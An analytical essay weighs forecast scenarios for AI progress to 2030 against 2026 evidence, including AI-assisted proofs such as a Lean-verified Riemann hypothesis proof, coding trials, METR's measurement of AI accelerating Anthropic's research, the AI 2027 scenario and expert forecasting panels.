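That idea dates from 6 October, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the manuscripts solve or make progress on 372 mathematics problems, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It solved or made progress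 on about 9% of them. People chose the problems and sorted the output but hardly guided the mathematics. According to the Xena Project's *And the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof, so someone has to read the argument in the rest.

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the accompanying note. Alpöge's timeline begins with an OpenAI announcement about determinants on 6 October and ends less than six weeks later, on 16 November, with a proof of a more general form of the hypothesis.

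Humans did a much larger share of the work here than in August. Mathematicians had long known how to prove a simpler analogue of the hypothesis using Stepanov's argument, which depends on multiplicity, roughly how many times over something is zero. Multiplicity has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas that worked in a toy version of the problem, and he found the right setting in which to try them. This led him and Claude to examine chains of operations called theta lifts, each of which imitates multiplicity. Claude then suggested making the chain extremely long, equal in length to the square root of the range of numbers under study. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," and he expected that suggestion alone to astonish other mathematicians.

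A model with encouragement produced a large partial result in August, and a model with Alpöge choosing the direction produced the whole proof in November. We can't tell from these two cases how much Alpöge's guidance helped, because AI can improve a lot in three months and OpenAI's result had appeared in between.

The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). They checked that their library states the hypothesis properly, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that every step is valid. They used several independent checking programs, two of which have been formally proven never to accept a false proof. Sutherland had already found on the first day that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms (*Verification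 files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

People were sure the proof was right well before they understood it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, used three companies' AI tools to draft a guide that mathematicians could read. Two days after the announcement, the guide was 265 pages long and still reduced the argument to thirteen hypotheses that it did not fully prove. A shortened Lean proof followed on 25 November. It had 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length.

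Computer scientists got a similar result in the same week. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. A method from the 1990s finds one in time proportional to the size of the network, but it depends on random choices. For decades, no one knew whether a method without randomness could be as fast. On 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted one that is. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified the result.

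In the scenario where progress stalls, AI systems in 2030 can do some university-level mathematics but still struggle with novel problems. That description was already out of date for mathematics by the end of 2026. In the "progress slows" scenario, systems in 2030 reason about structured problems at the level of researchers, but AI's best mathematical results in 2026 are already well above what most researchers ever achieve. In this one field, AI has reached or passed the level described for 2030 in the "progress continues" scenario.

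The famous results may just be the problems that happened to suit AI, since developers publish their successes. That could reasonably explain the 372 problems out of 4,000. It explains the Riemann hypothesis less well, because that was the challenge people had most often named in advance, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, points out in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. A week before the announcement, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus still expected a proof around 2035.

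But most of this evidence is consistent with the "narrow tool" variant of "progress stalls", which already allows for better theorem proving. Systems in that variant cannot chain tasks together, which fits 2026 badly because the Fermat project chained together thousands. Apart from that, whether AI is a narrow tool depends on how well it does outside mathematics and programming.

### Creativity, people and robots

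In 2025, AI matched or beat people on standard tests of creativity, such as thinking of unusual uses for a household object, though it may have learned good answers from the internet. Its ideas clustered around common themes, and it was worse than people at judging which ideas were original. Readers rated its short stories as less novel and more alike than people's stories.

Claude's suggestion for the length of the chain of theta lifts was valuable, new and surprising to an expert, so it is hard to claim that AI cannot have any original ideas. Hobbs and colleagues had allowed for this. They describe AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that generates many candidate algorithms, tests them automatically and develops the best ones further. A poor sense of originality does little harm there because the tests remove the bad ideas, but there is no such test for a short story. The stories in that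 research came from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now very old models, so they are weak evidence about how current ones write.

The evidence on social interaction is older and more mixed. In short text conversations, GPT-4.5 persuaded people that it was human more often than real humans did. GPT-4 passed standard tests of reasoning about what other people believe, but did worse than chance in one experiment after researchers changed the tasks slightly. Keeping track of several people at once, remembering them for months and maintaining a stable character are harder, and better continual learning would probably help with all three.

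The OECD's comparison of AI with occupations uses the 2024 ratings, so it cannot show whether the gap has narrowed since then. The results in mathematics don't show this either, because a proof checker doesn't measure how people feel about a proof.

Robots are hard to train even when their success is easy to check. A camera can often show whether a robot has put a cup on the shelf. But each attempt takes time, wears out hardware and may break the cup, while a model can attempt a mathematics problem thousands of times in parallel. Simulations avoid these problems, but skills learned there often fail in real rooms. Hobbs and colleagues name a lack of good data as one of the main obstacles, along with poor performance in new surroundings and on long sequences of actions.

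By the 2026 report, robots running the newest models could follow an instruction like "clean the kitchen" in an unfamiliar kitchen under controlled conditions. They still struggled with unusual shapes and unexpected events. These robots are more capable than the simplest version of the "progress stalls" scenario allows, but much less capable than those in "progress continues". Cheaper robot parts could speed up progress by letting more laboratories collect data. The 2026 results in mathematics don't make that more or less likely.

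### Does success carry over to work that is hard to check?

Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at any task with a definite test. This would cover a great deal, because many jobs that look impossible to check have parts that a computer can check, such as whether a budget adds up, a citation exists or a design meets a building code.

There is also some evidence of progress on tasks that people have to judge. Hobbs and colleagues cite a test of well-specified digital tasks from 44 occupations, from engineering to nursing, in which experts rated the AI's work as good as or better than a professional's 47.6% of the time. In September 2025, the ten text models that LMArena's users liked best were all released that year, so benchmark scores and human preference ratings had been rising together, regardless of how GPT-5 fared.

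The OECD paper, however, states that gains from reasoning training appear to carry over less well than gains from pretraining. Bengio and colleagues wanted much more testing of such training in fields like law. Even in programming, a computer can't check everything people need. In one study they cite, an AI agent wrote working code, but people still had to do considerable work on its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it.

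The tests that METR and Hong ran in November 2026 mostly support the sceptics. GPT-6.2 Astra was one of the models that fell short in Hong's test. It helped settle a question that had been open for decades by supplying the main ideas for the spanning tree algorithm, but it could not do ordinary work at a small research organisation to the standard of an employee.

Part of the explanation may be that occasional success is valuable in research, while ordinary work requires reliability. A mathematician who solved 9% of the open problems they were given would be among the greatest in history, but an office assistant who completed 9% of their tasks would soon be fired. When a computer or an expert can reliably recognise a success, failures waste only compute. Otherwise, someone has to check every piece of work, and an assistant that is only occasionally brilliant may save no time.

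If this is right, to become useful in such work AI needs greater reliability and a better ability to recognise when it is wrong, more than it needs a new kind of reasoning. Current methods have been improving both, though more slowly than they have improved mathematical ability. If they keep doing so, "progress continues" is plausible for most work on a computer, even if judging a good tender never becomes as easy as checking a proof. If the gains stay within fields where answers are easy to check, the outcome would be closer to the narrow-tool variant, but with far better mathematics than that variant envisaged.

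Continual learning is harder to judge, because large projects can rely on shared records instead for a long time. A better test would be whether a system used at one firm for six months does that firm's work better than an identical system newly given the same notes.

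## Could AI speed up its own development?

Unlike the other three scenarios, "progress accelerates" relies on AI systems contributing more and more to building their successors. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, points out that scientists have speculated about self-improving machines for decades. AI now does part of the daily work at the leading laboratories.

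AI that does some of the research could bring better AI sooner, and the better AI could then do more of the research. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. Bengio and colleagues write that if each advance also speeds up the next one, decades of progress could happen in years. Whether the loop speeds up or stalls depends on how much of the research AI can do, how much of the rest can't be sped up, and how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

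### A small model of the loop

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. The team spends 40 days writing code, 20 choosing ideas and interpreting results, and 40 waiting for experiments to run. (These numbers are invented.) The table shows what happens when AI speeds up different parts of the work.

| What AI changes | Coding | Ideas and analysis | Experiments | Total days | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
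| Nothing | 40 | 20 | 40 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Coding becomes 10 times faster | 4 | 20 | 40 | 64 | 1.6 |
| Coding takes no time | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 1.7 |
| Coding and ideas become 10 times faster | 4 | 2 | 40 | 46 | 2.2 |
| Coding and ideas take no time | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 2.5 |
| Coding and ideas become 10 times faster, and experiments take half as long | 4 | 2 | 20 | 26 | 3.8 |

The general formula is

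speed-up = 1 / (1 − a + a/s),

where a is the share of the time that AI affects and s is how much faster that part becomes. Making coding ten times faster saves 36 days, but making it infinitely fast saves only four more. After that, AI has to take over other kinds of work. Even then the project cannot become more than 2.5 times faster unless the experiments take less time, either because the laboratory has more compute or because somebody, or some AI system, is better at choosing which experiments to run.

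Thomas Kwa of METR applies the same reasoning to the amount of code a laboratory produces. If other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a limit. If that other work originally took half of everyone's time, the limit is double the old output. A laboratory that produces far more than this has either found a way round the bottleneck or is writing code it wouldn't have bothered with before.

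The model so far covers one project. To extend it to a feedback loop, suppose the first new generation of AI takes 12 months to develop and each generation makes research 1.5 times faster. Each generation also needs more research than the last, because researchers have already found the easier ideas. The next table shows how many months each generation takes.

| Generation | 20% more research each time | 20% more, but research can be at most 2.5 times faster | 50% more research each time | 80% more research each time |
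|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 12 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 12 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 6.1 | 8.3 | 12 | 20.7 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 10.0 | 12 | 24.9 |
| 6 | 3.9 | 11.9 | 12 | 29.9 |

AI speeds up research by the same amount in every column, but progress accelerates in one, stays level in another and slows in a third. The outcome depends on whether research speeds up more quickly than it gets harder. The OECD's accelerating task-length curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, is based on the assumption that it does.

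The column with a limit of 2.5 is the most awkward for forecasters because it matches the runaway case exactly for three generations. Then waiting for experiments takes up all the remaining time, and by the sixth generation the pace is back where it started. So a few years of acceleration would not show that the loop can keep going.

### Tests and trials up to 2025

METR's RE-Bench, a benchmark cited by Bengio and colleagues, compares AI agents with people at research engineering. On the same seven tasks, the agents did better than people with a two-hour limit and worse with an eight-hour limit. Agents quickly found decent solutions and then stopped improving, while people started slowly and kept getting better. These results are from 2024, and the models tested are now very old.

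Like METR's other tasks, these are tidier than real work. Bengio and colleagues add that in real AI research, it can take a long time to learn whether a new algorithm improves a model.

Other evidence comes from randomised trials of coding assistants, and it conflicts. Hobbs and colleagues cite three results:

- At Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, developers with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks. The trials covered 4,867 developers. The companies gave a random selection of them GitHub Copilot, which at the time mainly suggested code as they typed.
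- In a trial with 151 participants, most of them professional developers, people using AI added a feature to an existing program in about 30% less time. Other developers then extended the code without AI, to test whether it was harder to maintain, and found no clear difference.
- In METR's trial, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for about five years on average. Chance decided, task by task, whether they could use AI. With it they took 19% longer.

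The developers in METR's trial had expected AI to save them 24% of their time. Afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

Differences in the work may explain much of the conflict between these results. People who know a large program well gain less from AI suggestions and lose more time checking bad ones. This would weaken the loop, because the staff of an AI laboratory resemble METR's developers more than they resemble the average programmer. Even the favourable results imply only a small speed-up. If the 30% saving applied to all the coding in the 100-day project, the project would still take 88 days.

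In newer data that METR reported in February 2026, developers returning from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, though the uncertainty range for each estimate included no effect. The trial had also become hard to run. Many developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and those were probably the tasks where it helped most. METR thought the true gain was probably larger than its estimates, but could not say by how much.

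### A forecast of compressed progress

Bengio and colleagues also cite a pilot study that METR (2025) ran with the Forecasting Research Institute, in which forecasters estimated the chance that six years of AI progress could happen in two. The participants were eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", generalists with an excellent record of predicting many kinds of events.

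The question concerned "effective compute", which combines growth in compute with improvements in algorithms. If a developer uses twice as much compute, and its algorithms need only half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow at least as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

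| Condition | AI forecasting experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |

Under this condition, the superforecasters raised their estimate to 18%, while the experts barely changed theirs. The two groups' estimates moved closer together mainly because the sceptical superforecasters found the condition impressive. Bengio and colleagues write that forecasters' estimates "increased to 18%", which sounds as if both groups had moved.

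Neither the experts nor the superforecasters would have learned much from seeing AI beat people at RE-Bench's day-long tasks, since many participants already expected that by 2027. The experts thought threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

Tripling the growth rate of effective compute would require algorithms to improve about six times as fast as before if physical compute only kept to its trend. Both groups thought a significant acceleration in physical compute unlikely. The estimate uses the growth rates that Bengio and colleagues give, fivefold a year for compute and about threefold for algorithms. At those rates, algorithms contribute about 40% of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale.

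Eight experts is a very small sample, and only one of them had a doctorate in computer science. METR calls the results suggestive, and some participants seem to have understood the question differently. The 20% figure is best read as a sign that informed people took rapid acceleration seriously in 2025 but did not expect it.

### What the laboratories measured in 2026

By 2026, AI wrote 75% of new code at Google, up from 25% in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Human developers review the AI-written code. Engineers and AI agents completed one complicated code migration six times faster than was possible a year earlier.

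In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

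These findings are consistent. If AI did three quarters of the coding in the 100-day project instantly, the project would still take 70 days, and longer if people had to steer most of the changes. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research.

They are harder to reconcile with what Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said a month later. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that, in an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that he also credited it for the faster release schedule, with four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. AI now helps to design models, tune their settings, generate training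 data and find bugs, but Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs by itself.

The situation may have changed between the two statements, since three of the four models came out after Argon. The statements may also be about different things, since AI could help a company release models more often, and be a major factor in each one, without making capability rise faster than its old trend. The October statement deserves more weight on the question of speed because it rests on a measured trend, while Kavukcuoglu's rests on his judgement.

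Executives also have a financial reason to talk about self-improvement. At a conference in Berkeley in the summer of 2026, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, called self-improvement the core investment thesis behind the industry's capital spending, according to a report on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (Bao, 2026). Sekhon conceded that AI was still far from redesigning itself independently. Two researchers at the same event, Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind and Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI, expected recursive self-improvement in 2027 or 2028.

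Sales talk cannot explain everything the companies have said, though. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a statement signed by senior figures at several laboratories, including the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. The signatories say the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to control its pace. People who only wanted to impress investors would be unlikely to ask for that.

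The most detailed measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's research. They studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

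METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is an index combining many benchmark scores, on which Anthropic's models had gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). AP (2026) summarised this as Anthropic developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, the kind on which AI was already improving fastest.

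Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If progress is twice as fast as before, then on that estimate it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI. AI therefore multiplies the pace by about 1.7, the same speedup the 100-day project would get if coding took no time. Research itself must have sped up by more than that, because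 some progress comes from compute.

The 80% figure is the least certain of these numbers, and outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions, and it disclosed that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

There are still reasons to take the finding seriously. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. According to Mowshowitz, the change was hard to see from outside because the released models alone could be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged trend. The unreleased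 models rule out that explanation.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version had a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The factor matters because Anthropic uses dramatic acceleration as a warning sign in its safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

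METR had been much more critical of Anthropic's earlier evidence, which included a survey of the company's staff. METR's May 2026 review found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them, as METR's trial had shown.

OpenAI has a similar problem deciding what to count. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, tracks how much staff use AI agents, what this costs compared with human labour, how researchers spend their time, how many lines of code they change, how many experiments they run, and how OpenAI's models score on a capability index. Only the index comes close to measuring progress. A laboratory can run twice as many experiments and learn little more if nobody would previously have thought the additional ones worth the compute.

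Speeding up researchers is also a long way from replacing them. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent a training method by themselves. It gave recent models a problem that human researchers had solved in a paper the models had never seen. The researchers' solution was to have a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time, but their best attempts achieved only 15% of the improvement that the human solution did. This early result covers a single invention, and agents might do better on another. Still, it suggests that in late 2026 AI was mostly speeding up work that people had chosen and designed.

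### *AI 2027* and the bottlenecks

The best-known case for fast acceleration is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional company whose AI systems take over coding, then running experiments, and finally choosing what to research. AI makes the company's algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 and three times as fast by January 2027, and the company has superintelligent AI by the end of that year.

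AI 2027 accounts for bottlenecks. In March 2027, the company in its scenario runs 200,000 copies of an AI coder, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times human speed. Yet algorithms improve only four times as fast, because compute for experiments is scarce and extra coding brings diminishing returns. It argues that the speed-up would keep growing, even though compute does not grow much faster, because later systems have better research judgement and learn more from each experiment. In the 100-day project, this would mean repeatedly shortening the 40 days of experiments.

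At the end of 2025 the authors published a new model, which put the full automation of coding about three years later than their original model had. They changed the date mainly because they now expected less help from AI before it could do all the coding. In spring 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland moved their dates about a year and a half earlier.

METR's finding bears directly on that revision because it concerns the help AI gives before it can do everything. Mowshowitz considers a twofold speed-up several months ahead of *AI 2027*. The scenario's multipliers, however, apply only to algorithms, while METR's apply to overall capability. If algorithms contribute 40% of progress and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, METR's 1.9 corresponds to algorithms improving about 2.8 times as fast because of AI. *AI 2027* reaches that level around January 2027, so Anthropic would be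 two or three months ahead. On the same assumptions, METR's figure of 1.4, which includes other developers, corresponds to about 1.8 times, and there would be no lead.

Critics reply that the early part of the loop is easier than what follows. Hobbs and colleagues list energy and compute among the bottlenecks that could limit the gains, and point out that AI still struggled to produce the original ideas that research needs. They also cite work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on ideas becoming harder to find. For example, doubling the density of computer chips came to require 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

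That example supports both sides. Chips kept improving at about the same rate for decades, but only because the industry kept hiring more researchers. AI could supply additional researchers much faster than universities did, which is the argument for the loop. But it could not supply additional chips as quickly, so the added researchers would have to share a limited number of experiments.

How much AI can speed up its own development depends mainly on how far better judgement can replace experiments. If a good researcher learns as much from one well-chosen small test as a poor one learns from ten large ones, AI has a lot of room to improve. Judgement would help much less if, as some analysts believe, the important discoveries appear only in very large training runs. Epoch AI's result suggests that AI's judgement was still weak in October 2026, so neither side has evidence yet of what happens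 once it is good.

METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the following year, and some observers have extrapolated further. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. In it, Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to automating it by the end of that year. But Anthropic also removed the analysis of individual bottlenecks from METR's published report, so readers cannot see how close any of them is. One year of acceleration is equally consistent with the model's runaway column and its column with a limit.

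## How likely is each scenario?

Hobbs and colleagues give no probabilities because they believe that too much about AI's future is unknown to estimate them. The experts they consulted also pointed out that there may be obstacles and inventions nobody has thought of yet.

The OECD paper does give some indication of which scenarios are more likely, though, because the experts' expectations for AI in 2030 matched "progress slows" and "progress continues". All of them also thought a wide range of other outcomes plausible. Some could imagine "progress accelerates" or even superintelligence by 2030, some could imagine a halt, and others doubted that AI would match people even within decades. The International AI Safety Report's summary of the scenarios presents all four as plausible but omits that the experts expected one of the middle two.

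The hint deserves limited weight because it comes from only nine technical specialists, most of whom also had a role in the International AI Safety Report. Even a random sample of nine could miss a substantial minority view. If a share p of all such experts expected one of the extreme scenarios, the chance that a random sample of nine would include none of them is (1 − p)^9, which is 13% if p is 20% and 5% if p is 28%.

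The interviews also didn't cover how likely any outcome was, so the team couldn't tell whether an expert who expected "progress continues" would have given it a 90% chance or a 40% chance.

### Should the scenarios have numbers?

People who run forecasting projects have argued in general for giving probabilities, though nobody seems to have publicly criticised the OECD team for leaving them out. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, complain that public arguments about AI rarely lead to forecasts precise enough to be proved wrong. If a question is vague, people with opposite views can each claim afterwards that they were right. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Ezra Karger, who leads the panel, as saying that "good forecasts matter" when AI might automate an appreciable share of white-collar tasks.

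"Plausible" could mean a 5% chance or a 50% chance, and decisions often depend on which. Suppose the owner of the electrical firm in the earlier examples can spend £20,000 on training a new estimator. The training will be worth £50,000 to her if AI progress stalls or slows, and nothing if AI learns to write the bids. She should pay for it only if those two scenarios together have more than a 40% chance, which she can't tell from knowing only that all four scenarios are plausible.

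Readers may also assign their own probabilities. Some may treat the scenarios as equally likely, which gives the two extremes a combined probability of 50%, though the interviewed experts did not expect either extreme. Others may choose the scenario that suits them. For example, a minister who wants to cut a retraining budget could plan for a stall in AI progress and cite the OECD in support.

The argument against giving probabilities is based on the deep uncertainty that the British Government Office for Science describes. If nobody knows even the range of possible outcomes, an exact figure is a guess that looks like a measurement, and people may remember it after they have forgotten the warnings. The owner can also decide without probabilities by choosing an option that works tolerably in all four scenarios, such as training an existing employee part-time.

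This is a good argument against publishing one exact figure for each scenario, but a weaker one against publishing a range. The OECD team could have asked each expert for rough probabilities and shown how much the answers differed. Readers would have learned more about the uncertainty from that than from the word "plausible".

Forecasters can also quantify the consequences of a scenario without saying how likely it is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes a survey of this kind, in which the answers for rapid progress include a ten-year rise in life expectancy. A health ministry could use such forecasts alongside the OECD's scenarios, though it still wouldn't know how much to spend on preparing for each.

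### How the expert panel works

The Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel began in June 2025 and asks the same people for forecasts every month. According to Murphy and colleagues, 339 experts took part in its first three rounds: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions. Each survey has five or six questions and took experts a median of 44 minutes.

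For a quantity such as a test score, each person usually gives three numbers: a low, a middle and a high value. They think the result has a 25% chance of being below the low value, a 50% chance of being below the middle value, and a 25% chance of being above the high value. The "median expert" refers to the middle answer when the Institute ranks everyone's answers.

The panel pays prizes for accuracy under rules that reward people for stating what they really believe. The simplest such rule is the Brier score:

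penalty = (p − x)²

Here p is the stated probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance. If she reports 70%, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she reports 100%, it rises to 0.30. Such rules work best for questions that will soon have an answer, which is one reason the panel asks about the next year or two as well as 2030 and 2040.

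This is a much broader group than the OECD's nine interviewees, but it is not a random sample of experts. Only about 7% of the roughly 4,000 people on the Institute's lists completed a survey. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents. Employees of leading AI companies made up 18% of those invited but 8% of respondents. Adjusting for such differences hardly changed the results, but the adjustment can't correct for traits the Institute didn't record, such as how much people enjoy forecasting.

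The experts disagree a great deal. Across the questions, about half the variation in the forecasts comes from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. An average forecast can therefore suggest far more agreement and certainty than the experts have.

### What the panel said about slow and rapid progress

One of the panel's first questions was about the likelihood of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, in scenarios similar to the OECD's. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. In the slow scenario, AI is a widely useful assistant but doesn't transform society. On average, experts gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%, which leaves 49% for the moderate one.

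The question was what share of panellists would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. Murphy and colleagues first misreported these answers as the chances of each scenario. After readers objected, the Institute corrected its wording, and Wladawsky-Berger quotes the new version.

The difference matters because the same answers could reflect different forecasts. If everyone were certain that in 2030 the panel would split 23% for rapid, 49% for moderate and 28% for slow, the answers would be the same, but the chance that most panellists would choose "rapid" would be zero. A 23% chance that the whole panel would choose "rapid" would also produce the same figure. Even professional forecasters misread one of their own numbers, which supports the OECD's caution about using them. But readers could spot the mistake only because the Institute had published a precise question and answer.

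The rapid scenario resembles "progress accelerates" fairly closely, at least for intellectual work. The slow scenario is harder to place because Murphy and colleagues describe it in one passage as a plateau close to current levels, which sounds like "progress stalls", but it also includes a widely useful assistant, which is closer to "progress slows". Panellists had to choose the best match out of three, so someone who expected a complete standstill would also have had to choose "slow". The 28% therefore can't be divided between the OECD's first two scenarios.

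### The FrontierMath forecast

The panel's forecast about FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, is easier to check. Bengio and colleagues report that experts saw a 50% chance of AI solving 55% of the problems by 2027 and 75% of them by 2030. The best score when the panel answered was 19%. The median member of the public expected AI to solve only 50% by 2030, while 23% of the experts expected it to solve at least 90%.

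Bengio and colleagues call the problems "undergraduate-level", which makes the forecast sound more modest than it was. Epoch AI, which created the test, says in *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* that they range from upper-undergraduate level to problems that challenge winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Epoch AI gave eight teams of outstanding students and specialists four and a half hours to solve 23 of them. OpenAI's o4-mini beat the average team but not the combined score of all eight.

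By October 2025, the best result in a single run was 29%, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025). Across all models and attempts, 57% of the problems had been solved at least once. LLM Stats, a site that collects test results, later listed GPT-5.4 at 47.6%. At first sight, AI was approaching the forecast for 2027 and was well short of the one for 2030.

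But Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of the test's problems, which Epoch AI corrected or removed in a new version in June 2026. The panel's forecast concerned the main set of 300 problems, of which Epoch AI corrected 123 and removed five. If a model could never get credit for a faulty problem, the highest possible score on the old set was about 57%, which is also the share that models had solved at least once by October 2025. The match may be partly a coincidence, since some of the errors probably didn't affect the answer.

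If the faulty problems were unsolvable and the LLM Stats figure comes from the old set, as seems likely, GPT-5.4 would have solved about 83% of the sound problems, more than the median expert expected by 2030. OpenAI has since replaced that model with stronger ones. Similarly, the 19% that panellists saw as a starting point would have been about 33%. The experts would still have been too cautious, but partly because the faulty test made AI look less capable than it already was.

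A score of 75% fits "progress slows" or "progress continues" much better than it fits the main version of "progress stalls", in which AI still struggles with novel problems. The score doesn't show which of the first two is more likely, because it measures only performance on mathematics problems with checkable answers.

### Eight-hour tasks and AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts, made in April and May 2026, of when AI would complete software tasks that take people eight hours, with 80% success. These forecasts are unusually easy to compare with the OECD's scenarios, because the scenarios' task-length curves also give dates. GPT-5's task length at 80% success was 26 minutes, so reaching eight hours takes 4.2 doublings. The table starts from 26 minutes in October 2025 and applies the OECD's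 assumptions.

| Forecast or scenario | Date of eight-hour tasks at 80% success |
|---|---|
| Progress accelerates | November 2027 |
| Progress continues | March 2028 |
| Median superforecaster | 2028 |
| Progress slows | September 2029 |
| Median expert | 2030 |
| Median member of the public | 2037 |
| Progress stalls | Not by 2030 |

The superforecasters' date matches "progress continues", while the experts' date is slightly later than "progress slows" implies. This comparison covers only software. A forecaster could expect rapid progress in software and very little in robotics, which would fit none of the main scenarios.

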